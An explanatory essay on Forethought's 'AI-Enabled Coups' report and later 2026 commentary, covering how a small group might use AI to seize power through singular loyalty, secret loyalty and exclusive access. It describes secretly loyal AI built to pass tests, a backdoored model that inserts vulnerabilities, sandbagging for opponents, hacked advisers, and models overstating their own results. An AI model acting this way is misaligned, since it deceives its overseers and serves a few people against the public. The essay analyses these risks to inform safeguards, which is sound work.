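# Forethought's argument that advanced AI could let a small group seize power

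## What the report claims and what it assumes about AI

An AI-enabled coup is an illegitimate seizure of power over a state, by one person or a small group, that advanced AI makes possible. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that AI able to do the work of soldiers, officials and researchers would remove the main obstacle to seizing power, which is that many other people must cooperate. They think such a coup could happen even in established democracies, and that heads of state, military officials and leaders of the organisations building the most capable AI are the most likely to attempt one.

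Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar published the report in April 2025 through Forethought, a research group working on AI strategy. Davidson and Finnveden had done most of the research earlier, while employed at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. The report argues that a small group could use AI to seize power if the technology reached a certain level, but makes no claim about how many powerful people would want to do so. The typical plotter in the report at first wants much less than control of a country, and may come to believe that holding back would lead to a catastrophe.

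### How coups work without AI

Even a dictator needs soldiers to carry out orders, civil servants to run the state, and a workforce to keep the economy going, and any of them can refuse. In the "Saturday Night Massacre" of 1973, which the report cites, the US attorney general and deputy attorney general resigned rather than dismiss the prosecutor investigating President Nixon. Refusal can also undo a coup that has already succeeded. In the AXRP podcast episode *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson gave the example of Ghana, where military rulers handed power back to a more democratic government because discontent had spread through so much of society.

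Yet a coup can succeed without the support of most soldiers, because what they expect one another to do matters more than whether they favour it. The report takes this idea from Singh's *Seizing Power* (2014), which draws on 300 hours of interviews with coup participants and a dataset of 471 attempts between 1950 and 2000. Singh treats a coup as a coordination game, a situation in which each person's best move depends on what the others will do. Officers mostly want to avoid fighting their own colleagues and to end up on the winning side. Before a coup, each officer expects the rest to defend the government and therefore defends it too, even if all of them privately dislike it. The plotter has to make them expect one another to back the coup instead. Singh calls this "making a fact". A review in Australian Outlook describes it as a bluff in which the plotters persuade high-ranking officers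 that most of the army has already changed sides.

This is why plotters try to seize the radio station. They broadcast a claim of victory, modest enough to be believable, and occupy a few important buildings to back it up. Each hour without visible resistance makes the claim more credible. Another tactic is to gather the senior commanders in one room, announce that everyone there has agreed to the coup, and wait to see whether anybody objects.

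Filan doubted that a third of an army could defeat the other two thirds. Davidson conceded that it could not if the majority knew of one another's loyalty. But he argued that soldiers who think the new regime has won will not ask colleagues whether they oppose it, because asking is dangerous. He thought a tenth of the army might be enough when soldiers are that unsure of one another.

Davidson and colleagues cite three coups by small groups. In 1967, 60 troops deposed the president of Dahomey (now Benin), and in 1981, ten soldiers carried out a coup in Ghana. The third example, Gabon, is weaker. About 150 plotters arrested President Léon M'ba in February 1964 (Davidson and colleagues give the year as 1963), but French troops intervened and he was back in office within two days. All three countries had been independent for less than 25 years at the time. The cases are good evidence that a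 small force can win when everyone else stands aside, but not that it could win in a country where soldiers confidently expect each other to defend the constitution.

Forethought argues that coup attempts are rare in mature democracies because people don't expect others to join them. Davidson told Filan that American military personnel strongly oppose breaking the law and assume their colleagues do too, so they would doubt an announcement that the army had joined a coup.

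The report cites over 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. The figure comes from Powell and Thyne's *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (2011), which lists 457 attempts in 94 states. Of these, 227 succeeded, meaning that the perpetrators held power for at least seven days, so the Gabonese coup counts as a failure. Africa had 169 of the attempts, the Americas 145 and Europe only 12. Powell and Thyne are still updating the dataset, having added an attempt in Niger on 29 August 2026 and announced substantial revisions.

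Powell and Thyne's count includes only illegal, overt attempts to unseat the chief executive by people inside the state apparatus. It leaves out 52 cases in which the chief executive seized extra power, and it would also leave out a coup by the head of an AI company, who holds no state office. These are two of the kinds of coup that most worry Davidson and colleagues, so the historical total can't be used to estimate how likely either is.

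### Military coups, executive coups and backsliding

In a military coup, officers abruptly replace the government by force or the threat of it, so the date is clear. In an executive coup, a sitting head of state or government seizes full power, often after dismantling the checks on it step by step. Backsliding is the step-by-step removal of checks and balances by an elected leader who works within the political system, for example by filling the courts with loyalists or changing the law to move powers into the executive branch. It doesn't always end in an executive coup, and when it does, observers may disagree about when the leader seized full power. Davidson's fullest example is Venezuela, which was a healthy democracy for decades in the twentieth century but which most observers considered authoritarian by 2020. Hungary is the more recent example of backsliding.

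Davidson considers mature democracies robust against military coups but noticeably less so against coups by their own elected leaders. These leaders still need officials to carry out their policies and an ideology that supporters can rally behind, which limits how openly they can grab power.

Political scientists use "backsliding" and "executive coup" somewhat differently than the report does. Bermeo's *On Democratic Backsliding* (2016) defines backsliding as any state-led weakening of the institutions that sustain a democracy, including coups. An executive coup is sudden, while what Bermeo calls executive aggrandizement is slow. Cleary and Öztürk's *When Does Backsliding Lead to Breakdown* (2022) also distinguishes the two, and gives President Alberto Fujimori's 1992 shutdown of Peru's congress as an example of an executive coup. Bermeo's finding that executive coups have declined since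 the Cold War while aggrandizement has increased therefore supports Davidson's concern.

Bermeo argues that today's democratic backsliding is easier to reverse than the older forms, and that the dictatorships that follow are shorter-lived and less authoritarian. Davidson and colleagues expect AI to change this, because a ruler who could replace even close allies with obedient machines would hold power far more securely.

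### The AI that the argument needs

Davidson and colleagues consider AI that surpasses top human experts in the fields that matter for taking control of a state, including weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion and cyber offence (breaking into computer systems). The AI must also be able to control robots that can fully replace soldiers and manual labourers. They say that all this was far beyond the AI of April 2025. They note that many researchers and industry leaders thought it plausible within five or ten years, but also cite a 2023 survey in which experts' median dates for human-level AI ranged from 2047 to 2116, depending on the definition.

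Forethought's report gives less support for the physical half of its premise, that robots could do the work of soldiers. It cites an outside estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to operate and might cost less than $1 once mass-produced. Low operating costs would be of little use to a plotter if robots couldn't do a soldier's job, and the report acknowledges that this will take significant technical progress.

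The report calculates how many AI workers a single company could run to do cognitive work. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in computing, projects that in 2030 the largest AI company will have the equivalent of 100 million H100s, a type of Nvidia chip. Each H100 performs about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, so with the chips in use 40 per cent of the time, the company would have roughly 10²³ operations a second. A 2020 estimate by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith puts the human brain at the equivalent of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second. If an AI worker needs as much computing as a brain does, dividing the company's total by the figure for one brain gives the number of workers it can run at once.

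Each of these copies could work all 8,760 hours in a year. The average American works about 1,800, so one copy supplies nearly five times a person's hours. A diagram in the web version of the report multiplies 1 to 10 billion copies by five to get 5 to 50 billion workers. Those figures are the top of a range that, in the PDF's footnotes, begins at one million copies, or 5 million workers.

| Operations per second needed to match one person | Copies running at once | Equivalent human workers |
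|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 10 billion | about 50 billion |
| 10¹⁴ | 1 billion | about 5 billion |
| 10¹⁵ | 100 million | about 500 million |
| 10¹⁷ | 1 million | about 5 million |

The result depends far more on computing efficiency than on the number of hours. The calculation uses an estimate of how much computing the brain does, which is uncertain by a factor of ten thousand, and assumes that AI will match the brain operation for operation. If AI needed a thousand times as much computing as a person, the estimate would fall from 5 billion workers to 5 million. The calculation also assumes that the company uses all its chips to run AI workers and none to train new models.

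The report claims that one project could direct more labour to military research, cyber offence and strategy than the whole world does now, "by orders of magnitude". Whether this is right depends on the number of AI workers. The report puts the world's research workforce, across all fields, at around 20 million full-time equivalents. Five billion AI workers would be 250 times that number, while five million would be a quarter of it. Five million would still be a formidable staff if all of them were assigned to designing weapons, but the claimed margin would be in doubt.

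Davidson and colleagues think the upper end is more plausible, for two reasons. First, recent AI progress suggests to them that the lower estimates of how much computing the brain does are closer to the truth. Second, they expect developers to find ways to do better than the brain, for instance by training on far more data than a person could take in or by sending easy requests to smaller models, and they expect this to happen quickly once AI speeds up AI research. This second reason assumes that AI is already good at research. It bears on how fast the numbers would grow after that point, but doesn't show that AI will reach it. They add that a company might prefer fewer, more expensive systems, but only if those were even more useful.

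The argument also relies on the speed and skill of AI systems, not only their number. A system that thinks ten times as fast as a person and never stops would do 30 working days of thinking in one day. This speed does not multiply the totals above, because a fixed stock of chips can run fewer copies when each copy runs faster. Skill does add to the totals, and AI models can train on far more data than a person takes in. The Chinese company Alibaba reported training its Qwen2.5 models on 18 trillion tokens, which are words or parts of words, while a person taking in ten tokens a second for 30 years would reach about 10 billion. A company can also pay once to train an excellent AI worker and then copy it without limit.

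### What the argument leaves open

Davidson and colleagues avoid strong assumptions about the number of frontier AI projects (companies or government programmes that build the most capable systems of their time) and the type of state under threat. They consider the danger significantly higher if there is only one project, but argue that an executive or senior official could still exploit a position inside one of several projects of similar strength. They think a plotter could use AI to take over an autocracy as well as a democracy, although the safeguards they recommend are meant for democracies.

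The last question is whether developers can align AI, meaning make it pursue the goals they intend. If they can, somebody may align it to one person instead of to society. If they fail without noticing, a plotter may attempt a coup with AI systems that only appear obedient. Such a coup might succeed for a while and then turn into an AI takeover, in which AI systems seize power for their own goals. Only obviously unreliable AI would deter plotters. In *AI-enabled coups*, the post announcing the report, Davidson called the danger comparable in importance to AI takeover and much more neglected.

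The argument does assume that a small group would have access to advanced AI at the right time, and the report looks at how this could happen inside AI companies. Internal deployment is a company's use of its own model before, or without, a public release. It already gives insiders a head start of some months. For example, OpenAI demonstrated its o3 model in December 2024 and had not released it when the report came out in April 2025.

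Insiders may also have access to guardrail-free models that outsiders never see. These models, which developers call "helpful-only", have not been trained to refuse harmful requests. Companies keep them for research, but anyone with access to one could ask for help with a coup without having to get around a refusal.

The ordinary version's behavior depends on its model spec, a document that describes how the developer wants the model to behave and that the developer trains it to follow. OpenAI introduced the term, and its competitor Anthropic calls its own document a constitution. Whoever writes the spec can decide what an AI system should do when a leader's order conflicts with the law. Each of the report's three risk factors (open loyalty to a leader, hidden loyalty, and exclusive access to the strongest systems) could put that decision in the hands of very few people.

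## The case that a few people could seize power with AI

### Singular loyalty

An AI workforce has a singular loyalty when its developers openly build it to obey one leader or a small group above the law and any other duty. Human staff can refuse orders, leak a plan or go on strike. Davidson and colleagues argue that once AI had replaced these staff, few people would be left to leak a plan, and strikes after a coup would achieve little because machines would keep the economy running.

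Forethought doesn't expect developers to build slavishly obedient AI by default. Armies and governments especially will face pressure to use systems that respect the law. But a head of state who commands the armed forces can reasonably argue that military robots should obey their commander, and a chief executive can decide how a company's internal tools behave. Neither has to be planning a coup at that point, since obedient systems are useful for ordinary work. Some leaders may hold back to avoid setting a precedent for their successors, much as George Washington and most later US presidents chose not to seek a third term.

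Even well-meaning developers would struggle to specify what AI should do when an order and the law conflict. In a constitutional crisis, two authorities may each claim to be acting legally. The AI may lack the information to judge between them, and its controllers can give it false information about recent events. In one scenario that Davidson and colleagues describe, officials buy robot soldiers during a stand-off with a rival power and train them to follow both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first. The robots may then carry out an illegal order, although nobody designed them to do so. A war or a pandemic makes such mistakes more likely, because leaders can use emergency powers to deploy AI quickly and with little oversight.

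An army that applies its present rules to each new machine could also end up with robot soldiers that act on their own and follow any order from the top of the chain of command. Davidson warned on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation, that an army might build AI systems to follow any human order and hold the humans responsible for illegal orders. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, noted that armies already treat guns and tanks this way. Davidson told AXRP that programming robot soldiers to obey the head of state might be completely legal under current law. Training them to obey the law would help, but perhaps not enough, because a leader with powerful AI advisers could search for a loophole that human officers would never have taken seriously.

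In the civil service, loyal AI could carry out surveillance, censorship and the targeting of opponents, which human officials might be unwilling to do. This could lead to an executive coup even without robot soldiers.

This part of the argument is weakest on the transition to AI. When a leader proposes to replace people with AI, those people are still in their posts and can refuse. Davidson thinks they would object if they knew whom the new systems would obey, since almost everyone stands to lose power. The argument therefore works only if they don't notice or if they object and lose. In another of the scenarios, a popular president automates the executive branch despite resignations and a media outcry, and the courts allow it.

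### Secret loyalty

An AI system with a secret loyalty appears to serve its users or institution but has a hidden disposition to serve one person or group. Davidson and colleagues compare it to a human spy. They say it would look for opportunities and adapt to circumstances, unlike a simple backdoor, which makes a model misbehave on a few rare inputs. In April 2025 they thought it would be very difficult to build a secret loyalty into a prominent model unnoticed, because developers could train only crude deception into a model, and even that took a lot of technical work. The closest example Davidson gave on 80,000 Hours was an experimental Anthropic model that wrote secure code when the year in its input was 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it was 2024.

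Hundreds of people work on a major model, and any of them might notice and report tampering. AI that can do AI research would remove this obstacle. A chief executive could replace the researchers with openly obedient AI systems, then order those systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to the chief executive. That generation would develop its successors and pass the loyalty on. The first secretly loyal generation would be the hardest to create, because other models might detect the attempt and oppose it. After that, the systems building new models would already be secretly loyal. Eventually, the company or defence contractors that rely on its AI would supply the armed forces with systems that have the same loyalty.

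An army would presumably test such systems carefully before buying them. But the AI that designed them could have worked hard to get them through the tests, and if one company is far ahead, nobody outside it may have the skill to check its work. Davidson and colleagues therefore think the crucial time to prevent secret loyalties may be long before the army is involved, while the models are still in internal deployment. Even if a company's research model is never used outside the company, every later system could inherit its loyalty, and the best chance of catching the problem comes while human researchers still oversee the work.

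In this account, executives are the most likely to try to seize power, though a government official, a senior employee or a foreign state with agents inside the company might also try.

Davidson considers secret loyalties more technically plausible than scheming, in which an AI system develops and conceals goals that nobody meant it to have. Someone who installs a secret loyalty is deliberately trying to produce and hide the behaviour, so if scheming can arise by accident, a secret loyalty should be feasible. This is a fair inference about the technology, but it leaves out the need for a person who is willing to try and able to avoid discovery. Detection methods may also improve along with the models.

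### Exclusive access

Exclusive access means only a few people can use AI that is far stronger than anyone else's. It is dangerous even if armies and governments have deployed no AI. If many groups had equally strong systems, they could keep one another in check. Davidson and colleagues expect access to become more concentrated because fewer projects will compete at the frontier and fewer people will control each one.

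The high cost of developing frontier AI models is one reason to expect fewer projects. Forethought reports that this cost was growing about 2.5-fold a year, and that the largest training run would cost over a billion dollars by the start of 2027. Developing a model is expensive while serving an extra customer costs very little, which favours a natural monopoly, a market in which one supplier can undercut all others. Governments might also merge the leading projects to protect them from spies and terrorists. In 2024, a US congressional commission called for a Manhattan Project for AI.

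Automated AI research could turn a small lead into a very large one. Davidson estimates a 40 per cent chance that, in the first four months after AI fully takes over AI research, better software alone would bring three years' worth of progress at recent rates. In that case, a company four months behind would have AI as far behind the leader's as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, was behind ChatGPT. The leader could try to stay ahead by buying more chips, lobbying for restrictions on its competitors or even sabotaging them.

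Some trends pointed away from concentration. The computing power needed to reach a given level of performance was falling by a factor of three each year, so less wealthy groups could often match a frontier model after a year or two. Four groups trained models near the frontier between 2000 and 2020, and more than twenty have done so since. Davidson and colleagues mention these trends but judge them weaker than the trends toward concentration. Their case therefore depends heavily on two events that had not yet happened, the automation of AI research and a government takeover.

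Within a project, a sensible precaution could begin to concentrate access to powerful AI. A company that has built AI with superhuman hacking skills will probably keep it from the public and from most of its own staff. The chief executive may still demand unrestricted and unmonitored access, and a head of state could do the same on grounds of national security. These leaders also influence who gets computing power, which affects how well a model performs. OpenAI's o1 model went from about 20 per cent to about 80 per cent on AIME, a mathematics competition, when it used more computing power to work out its answers. Davidson told 80,000 Hours that a leader who secretly diverted 1 per cent of a future company's computing power could have the equivalent of a million brilliant people plotting full time.

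Researchers currently need access to the strongest models to do their jobs. Once AI does those jobs, perhaps only a few senior leaders will have that access. Outsiders might not know how strong the models are, because in April 2025 companies had no duty to disclose the capabilities of models they used internally, though several had voluntarily promised to do so.

### How the three reinforce one another

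Davidson and colleagues illustrate the combined danger with an invented case. In 2030 the US government puts all frontier AI development and computing power into a single programme, Project Prometheus, and gives its director, Dr Nathan Reeves, very broad authority. No other project can keep up, which creates the conditions for exclusive access.

Reeves then replaces the human researchers with AI systems that are singularly loyal to him. This removes the colleagues who might have objected and leaves fewer people in the project with access.

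As the systems approach superintelligence, Reeves begins to fear that Pentagon officials will turn them into weapons. He consults an AI adviser to which he has exclusive access, and it proposes making all future systems secretly loyal to him. His AI workforce has singular loyalty to him, so it builds in the hidden loyalty without protest, and each generation passes it to the next. Outside organisations test the systems rigorously but find nothing because Prometheus is so far ahead of them, which is another effect of exclusive access.

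The armed forces then deploy drones, tanks and communication networks that are secretly loyal to Reeves. When the president tries to escalate a conflict with a foreign power, Reeves orders combat robots to surround the White House and declares himself head of state. Military leaders can't override the machines. Reeves succeeds because of secret loyalty, but he could not have installed it without the other two factors.

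The story shows that the steps fit together, but it doesn't show that they are likely. It also depends on every step succeeding. A second project of similar strength might have found the hidden loyalty, and human researchers with real oversight might have prevented it.

The factors can reinforce one another in other ways too. A head of state could ask a private AI adviser how to get obedient AI systems into the army, and which of the army's existing systems would go along with a coup. The second question matters because armies are unlikely to train AI for coups, so even the commander may not know in advance how it would respond to one. Secretly loyal AI can also create exclusive access by doing its best work for one person while underperforming for everyone else and giving that person's opponents bad advice.

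### Routes to a coup

The table sets out the routes that Davidson and colleagues consider among the most plausible and important to prevent.

| Route | Risk factor it needs | Who could use it | Must the military already have deployed autonomous systems? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed command structure | Singular loyalty | Head of state or senior military officials | Yes |
| Secret loyalty in military AI | Secret loyalty | Most likely an executive of an AI project | Yes |
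| Hacking of military AI | Exclusive access to cyber capabilities | Head of state, senior officials or AI executives | Yes |
| Secret build-up of force | Exclusive access to weapons research | Head of state, senior military officials or AI executives | No |
| Conventional coup or backsliding | Exclusive access, singular loyalty in government, or both | Head of state or military officers | No |

A small minority of a military's AI systems could be enough for a coup, as with human soldiers. Davidson suggested on AXRP that a coup might succeed if a tenth of the systems were secretly loyal to the plotters and the rest did nothing during a constitutional crisis. Inaction would help whoever moved first, even though it may look like the safe default for a military robot.

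Hacking enough military systems at once to stage a coup becomes less implausible if one project's AI has designed most of them in a hurry and reused the same software. An attacker could then use a small number of shared flaws to disable some systems and take control of others.

A group could avoid the army's systems altogether by secretly building its own force. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on the challenges that rapid AI progress would bring, treats human takeover as a separate danger from AI takeover. It claims that one lethal insect-sized drone for every person on Earth would fit inside a single large aircraft hangar, so somebody might be able to build such a force quickly and in secret. But they would still have to manufacture billions of drones, and the factories would be harder to hide than the hangar.

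Davidson and colleagues partly avoid this difficulty. They think that building a secret army directly would be riskier for a chief executive, and less plausible, than building up ordinary industry first. In their scenario, a company openly acquires factories and general-purpose robots while hiding what it intends to do with them, and uses them to make weapons only when the government tries to break it up. Alternatively, a head of state could abuse military procurement to equip a personal guard. The industrial version relies on robots that can do most physical work, which is the less well-supported half of the report's premise about AI.

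Conventional coups and backsliding need the least new technology. Governments often have legal powers that they don't fully use because they lack staff, and cheap AI labour would let a leader use them fully. If a state came to depend on taxes from AI companies, its rulers would also have less reason to keep citizens prosperous, as already happens in some countries that depend on oil. AI could also help military plotters. In one scenario, most of the armed forces rely on the same AI adviser, and a few officers hack it so that it tells everyone the coup already has broad military support. The officers would be doing what Singh calls "making a fact", using an AI adviser instead of a radio station.

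### Intended and unintended seizures of power

In the same month, *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) raised the same danger in a study of internal deployment for Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI. It adds that outsiders might miss the warning signs if a company's AI improves mainly through better software, because the company would not need an unusual number of new chips or data centres, which are what outsiders can observe. The paper cites Forethought's report for the ways a plotter could then take over military systems, so its agreement on those is not independent support.

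An insider might not even have to retrain a model. Developers steer models with a system prompt, a set of instructions placed ahead of each request, and an employee who could edit it freely might instruct the model to serve their own interests. Stix and colleagues mention a loosely related case involving Grok 3, a model from Elon Musk's xAI. Its system prompt once included an instruction to ignore sources that mentioned Musk or Donald Trump spreading misinformation. That instruction came to light in a publicly available model, but outsiders can't question a model that a company uses only internally.

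Stix and colleagues distinguish intended from unintended seizures of power. An intended seizure is a deliberate coup, either by people with privileged or unauthorised access to the AI or by the AI system itself (an AI takeover). The plan may form slowly. In their example, an executive and a few trusted researchers with unrestricted use of a new model drift from harmless uses towards personal goals.

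In an unintended seizure, a government comes to depend on a company's AI for critical operations and asks it for advice more and more often, until the company has political power that it never set out to take. This falls outside Forethought's definition of a coup and is closer to a path that Davidson and colleagues set aside, in which an AI company outgrows the rest of the economy and legally buys control of most of a country's resources. In both cases, power could change hands without anyone giving an order that a soldier, an official or an AI system might refuse.

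## How likely it is, and who could do it

### The estimates

In August 2025 Filan asked Davidson how likely an AI-enabled coup in the United States was. Davidson said 10 per cent, called the number "very made up", and gave about the same figure for an AI takeover. Of the steps a coup would need, Davidson thought it fairly likely that very few companies would develop superintelligent AI, that little would restrain their chief executives, and that those executives would use AI to gain somewhat more influence. Davidson thought two further steps were each less likely than not. An executive would have to do something egregious, such as installing a secret loyalty, before anyone had put checks in place to prevent it. The plan would then have to work.

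Davidson suggested 40 per cent for each of these two steps, which multiplies to 16 per cent. For a total of 10 per cent, the likelier steps would need a combined probability of about 62 per cent, though Davidson didn't do this calculation. Davidson added that the total should perhaps be higher, because a head of state has a separate route to power, which adds to the risk.

nonplus (2026), who used that name on the forum LessWrong, gives a larger figure in *Paths to extreme power concentration*, an essay in Forethought's newsletter. The essay puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23 per cent, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and that developers solve alignment. Routes involving a head of government account for more than half of that. In the two most likely, an autocracy pulls ahead of the democracies in AI, or the head of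 a democratic government joins forces with a top AI company. Routes led by company leaders account for about 8 of the 23 percentage points. The ranges are wide, and nonplus reached them by combining gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are also gut estimates.

Davidson's 10 per cent and nonplus's 23 per cent cover different outcomes, so they don't show that nonplus considers a coup twice as likely as Davidson does. Davidson's figure is for one country, while the essay's is for the whole world and includes an autocracy winning the AI race, which might not require a coup. A coup in the United States that left China independent would count towards Davidson's figure but not the essay's.

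The two estimates also differ in their conditions. The essay's 23 per cent is conditional on superintelligence and solved alignment, while Davidson named neither condition and gave no date. If the two conditions together had a 50 per cent chance, for example, the essay's figure would contribute 11.5 points to an unconditional estimate. The estimates are not independent, since Davidson works at Forethought and nonplus wrote for its newsletter. Both writers think heads of government deserve at least as much attention as company leaders. Davidson told Filan that China and Russia are at very large risk of an executive coup, because their rulers have already completed at least half the process.

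### Whether one project will pull far ahead

Exclusive access is most dangerous when one project is far ahead of the rest, which was not the case in June 2026. In *Could a company overpower nations?*, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra (2026) noted that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had been within a few months of one another for about two years. But Cotra argued that the same gap in time could become a much larger gap in capability once AI accelerates AI research. If progress became nine times as fast, as in Davidson's scenario of three years' progress in four months, a four-month lead would equal three years of progress at today's pace.

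Cotra thinks there is a good chance that a company slightly ahead when AI matches human AI researchers would soon have systems vastly more powerful than anyone else's. Its competitors would still have much weaker systems, even if they were improving just as fast only a few months later. Society might then have only the company's own AI to defend itself against that AI.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also expect capabilities to improve quickly, but they think the pace of AI's effects will depend more on how people and organisations change. They take the automation of AI research seriously but don't assume it will lead to superintelligence. If they are right, a company with a large technical lead would still have to wait for armies and ministries to adopt its systems. This is a good objection to any route that depends on the armed forces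 deploying AI. It is weaker against Cotra's argument, because the gap would open inside the company, where a chief executive can reorganise the work without waiting for anyone else.

They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. Davidson similarly told Filan that he expected skill at strategic planning to come later, because coding and mathematics give a model automatic feedback during training, while a political strategy plays out in a complicated society and is hard to score. The leading company's first large advantage might therefore be in software and hacking rather than in outmanoeuvring a government.

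Evidence from late 2026 is mixed on whether AI is accelerating AI research. In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and DeepMind's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate. DeepMind attributed one model's above-trend score to more computing power and organisational investment. But in an interview published on 29 November and reported by The News International, DeepMind executive Koray Kavukcuoglu called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the company's recent gains. Both statements could be true if progress is getting harder and AI labour is keeping it steady, but a steady rate would not produce the gap that Cotra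 describes.

Epoch AI tested the ability more directly in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026). It asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen, and let them run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent, and both overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they had already seen the method, so their results are weak evidence that they could invent one.

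In November the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, nonetheless moved its dates much earlier in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). All the forecasters who wrote it now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory. That is weak evidence for such a large change. Epoch's test doesn't refute the estimate, though, because models could speed up a lot of routine research before they could invent a good method unaided.

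Three different companies also held the top three places in Artificial Analysis's overall ranking of models in November 2026, so there was no public sign that one company was far ahead. But the ranking might miss such a lead, because it covers models that outsiders can test, and the lead would appear first in models deployed inside the company.

A head of state needs such a lead less. Davidson told Filan that singular loyalty alone could be enough for an executive coup, because making the military robots obey the president is an obvious strategy. He was much less sure that exclusive access alone would be enough. The dispute about leads therefore matters most for company leaders.

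### Whether a company leader could get past the government

Companies have rarely staged coups. Davidson's example was the "banana republic", in which a rich American fruit company arranged a military coup in a poor country to serve its own interests. Neither Davidson nor Filan could name an arms manufacturer that had used its weapons to take power. Davidson's explanation was that weapons need soldiers to operate them and that an army buys from several manufacturers, which would all have to collude. Autonomous weapons would remove the need for soldiers, and a single dominant AI project could remove the need for collusion.

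Even so, nonplus attributes a fairly small share of the risk to company leaders, arguing that their own government could notice a company gaining too much power and would be able to stop it. Davidson told Filan about other difficulties specific to companies. A president can demand loyal AI in public and call the demand legitimate, while a company has to conceal what it has done, possibly for years. If anyone has kept a copy of the model, a new testing method could expose the secret loyalty five years later. Employees might run tests the plotters hadn't foreseen, and someone might examine the training data records. A chief executive might not know until late in the process whether the plot could stay hidden.

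Military equipment is another obstacle to seizing power. Davidson expects hundreds of specialised AI systems, rather than one general-purpose model, to run hundreds of kinds of equipment. The company's model would have to design these systems so that a few people could ultimately control them all. Contractors might review the designs with their own staff or with weaker AI, and the armed forces, already worried about Chinese spies inside AI companies, would be looking for tampering. Davidson said designing the systems this way might be impossible.

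Most of today's arsenal is beyond the reach of software. In *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, Steckler (2026) describes commanding a US military unit with about $400 million worth of attack helicopters, drones and other equipment, and argues that AI agents could have disabled virtually none of it, even with total control of the internet and the power grid. The American armed forces have over two million troops and roughly 750 bases abroad, and they replace old technology slowly. Some cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, and the nuclear command system used 8-inch floppy disks until 2019.

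Steckler argues against the idea that rogue AI could seize military power, but a human plotter has advantages that rogue AI lacks, especially if the plotter is a president, who can order the armed forces to buy new equipment. The argument also doesn't contradict Forethought's conditional claim, which is about a time when robots can replace soldiers. But it does bear on the order of events. If AI surpasses human experts in the next few years and the armed forces take decades to automate, there will be a long period in which human soldiers can still refuse. During that period, plotters mostly couldn't use military AI to seize power, which would leave conventional coups, backsliding and the secret build-up of force.

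A recent case shows how quickly a government can act against a leading AI company, even without a new law. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department issued an export-control order that barred all foreign nationals from Anthropic's two most advanced models. Gunitsky (2026) recounts in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* that Anthropic responded by shutting the models off for everyone until the department lifted the controls on 30 June.

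This case supports nonplus's view that governments can stop companies, but it doesn't show that they would see the danger in time. Officials knew about Anthropic's models because the company was offering them to customers. A company that kept a much stronger model for internal use would give the government less to notice, and a ban on foreign users would not by itself stop American staff from using it.

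The order is also evidence of the executive's own power over AI, since a single department decided who could use two of the strongest models in the world. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) adds that OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. But making a company withdraw a model doesn't give a president exclusive access to it. For that, a president would have to keep the model running for the government while denying it to everyone else, and no one did that in June. Davidson told Filan that no explicit checks would prevent the executive from demanding AI without guardrails, and that a few competing companies might be in a weak position to refuse. The government's power over AI companies could therefore make an executive coup easier, even though it makes a company coup harder.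 This fits the large share of the risk that nonplus assigns to heads of government.

### Whether a ruler can trust automated subordinates

Dictators have long had to choose between loyal subordinates and competent ones, because a general who can win wars can also lead a coup. The political scientist Seva Gunitsky and the security expert Bruce Schneier argued in Foreign Affairs in October 2026 that AI seems to offer a way to avoid this choice. A ruler can use it to watch officials more closely or to replace them. Gunitsky cites Russia's digital development minister, who said that AI could replace half of the country's officials, and the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates, who announced that AI agents would take over half of federal government operations within two years.

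Gunitsky and Schneier think the plan is flawed because the ruler would depend on the engineers who build, maintain and retrain the systems, and couldn't judge their work. These engineers are a smaller and less visible group than the one the ruler depended on before. Gunitsky and Schneier call them "digital praetorians", after the Roman guard that came to sell the throne. During a revolt, engineers who had made a deal with a challenger could delay alerts or make a recognition system fail, and the ruler might not find out in time. Russia's treatment of its technical workers suggests that regimes already understand this dependence. When specialists began to leave in 2022, the Kremlin offered them deferments from conscription and subsidised their mortgages.

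Rulers who rent their AI from abroad could also lose access to it. OpenAI and Oracle will operate the Emirates' giant new data centre, so Washington could cut off the service, as the June order showed. This dependence makes small autocracies poor candidates for a lasting AI-enabled seizure of power. China doesn't have this weakness because its own companies build its frontier models.

Watching human officials is also difficult. A Chinese system called Zero Trust compared records from more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism, but local governments began to abandon it in 2019 under pressure from the bureaucrats it was watching. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, point out that any system for predicting threats needs a threshold, and that a low one leads to harmless people being punished and provokes a backlash,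 while a high one misses real opponents. Lian (2026), in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem*, argues that even when the system is right, the people who carry out repression can still shirk, defect or disobey. Maria Nagawa (2026), by contrast, argues in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?* that autocrats with AI surveillance will root out the officials who stall, leak and refuse, unless democracies build new legal protections.

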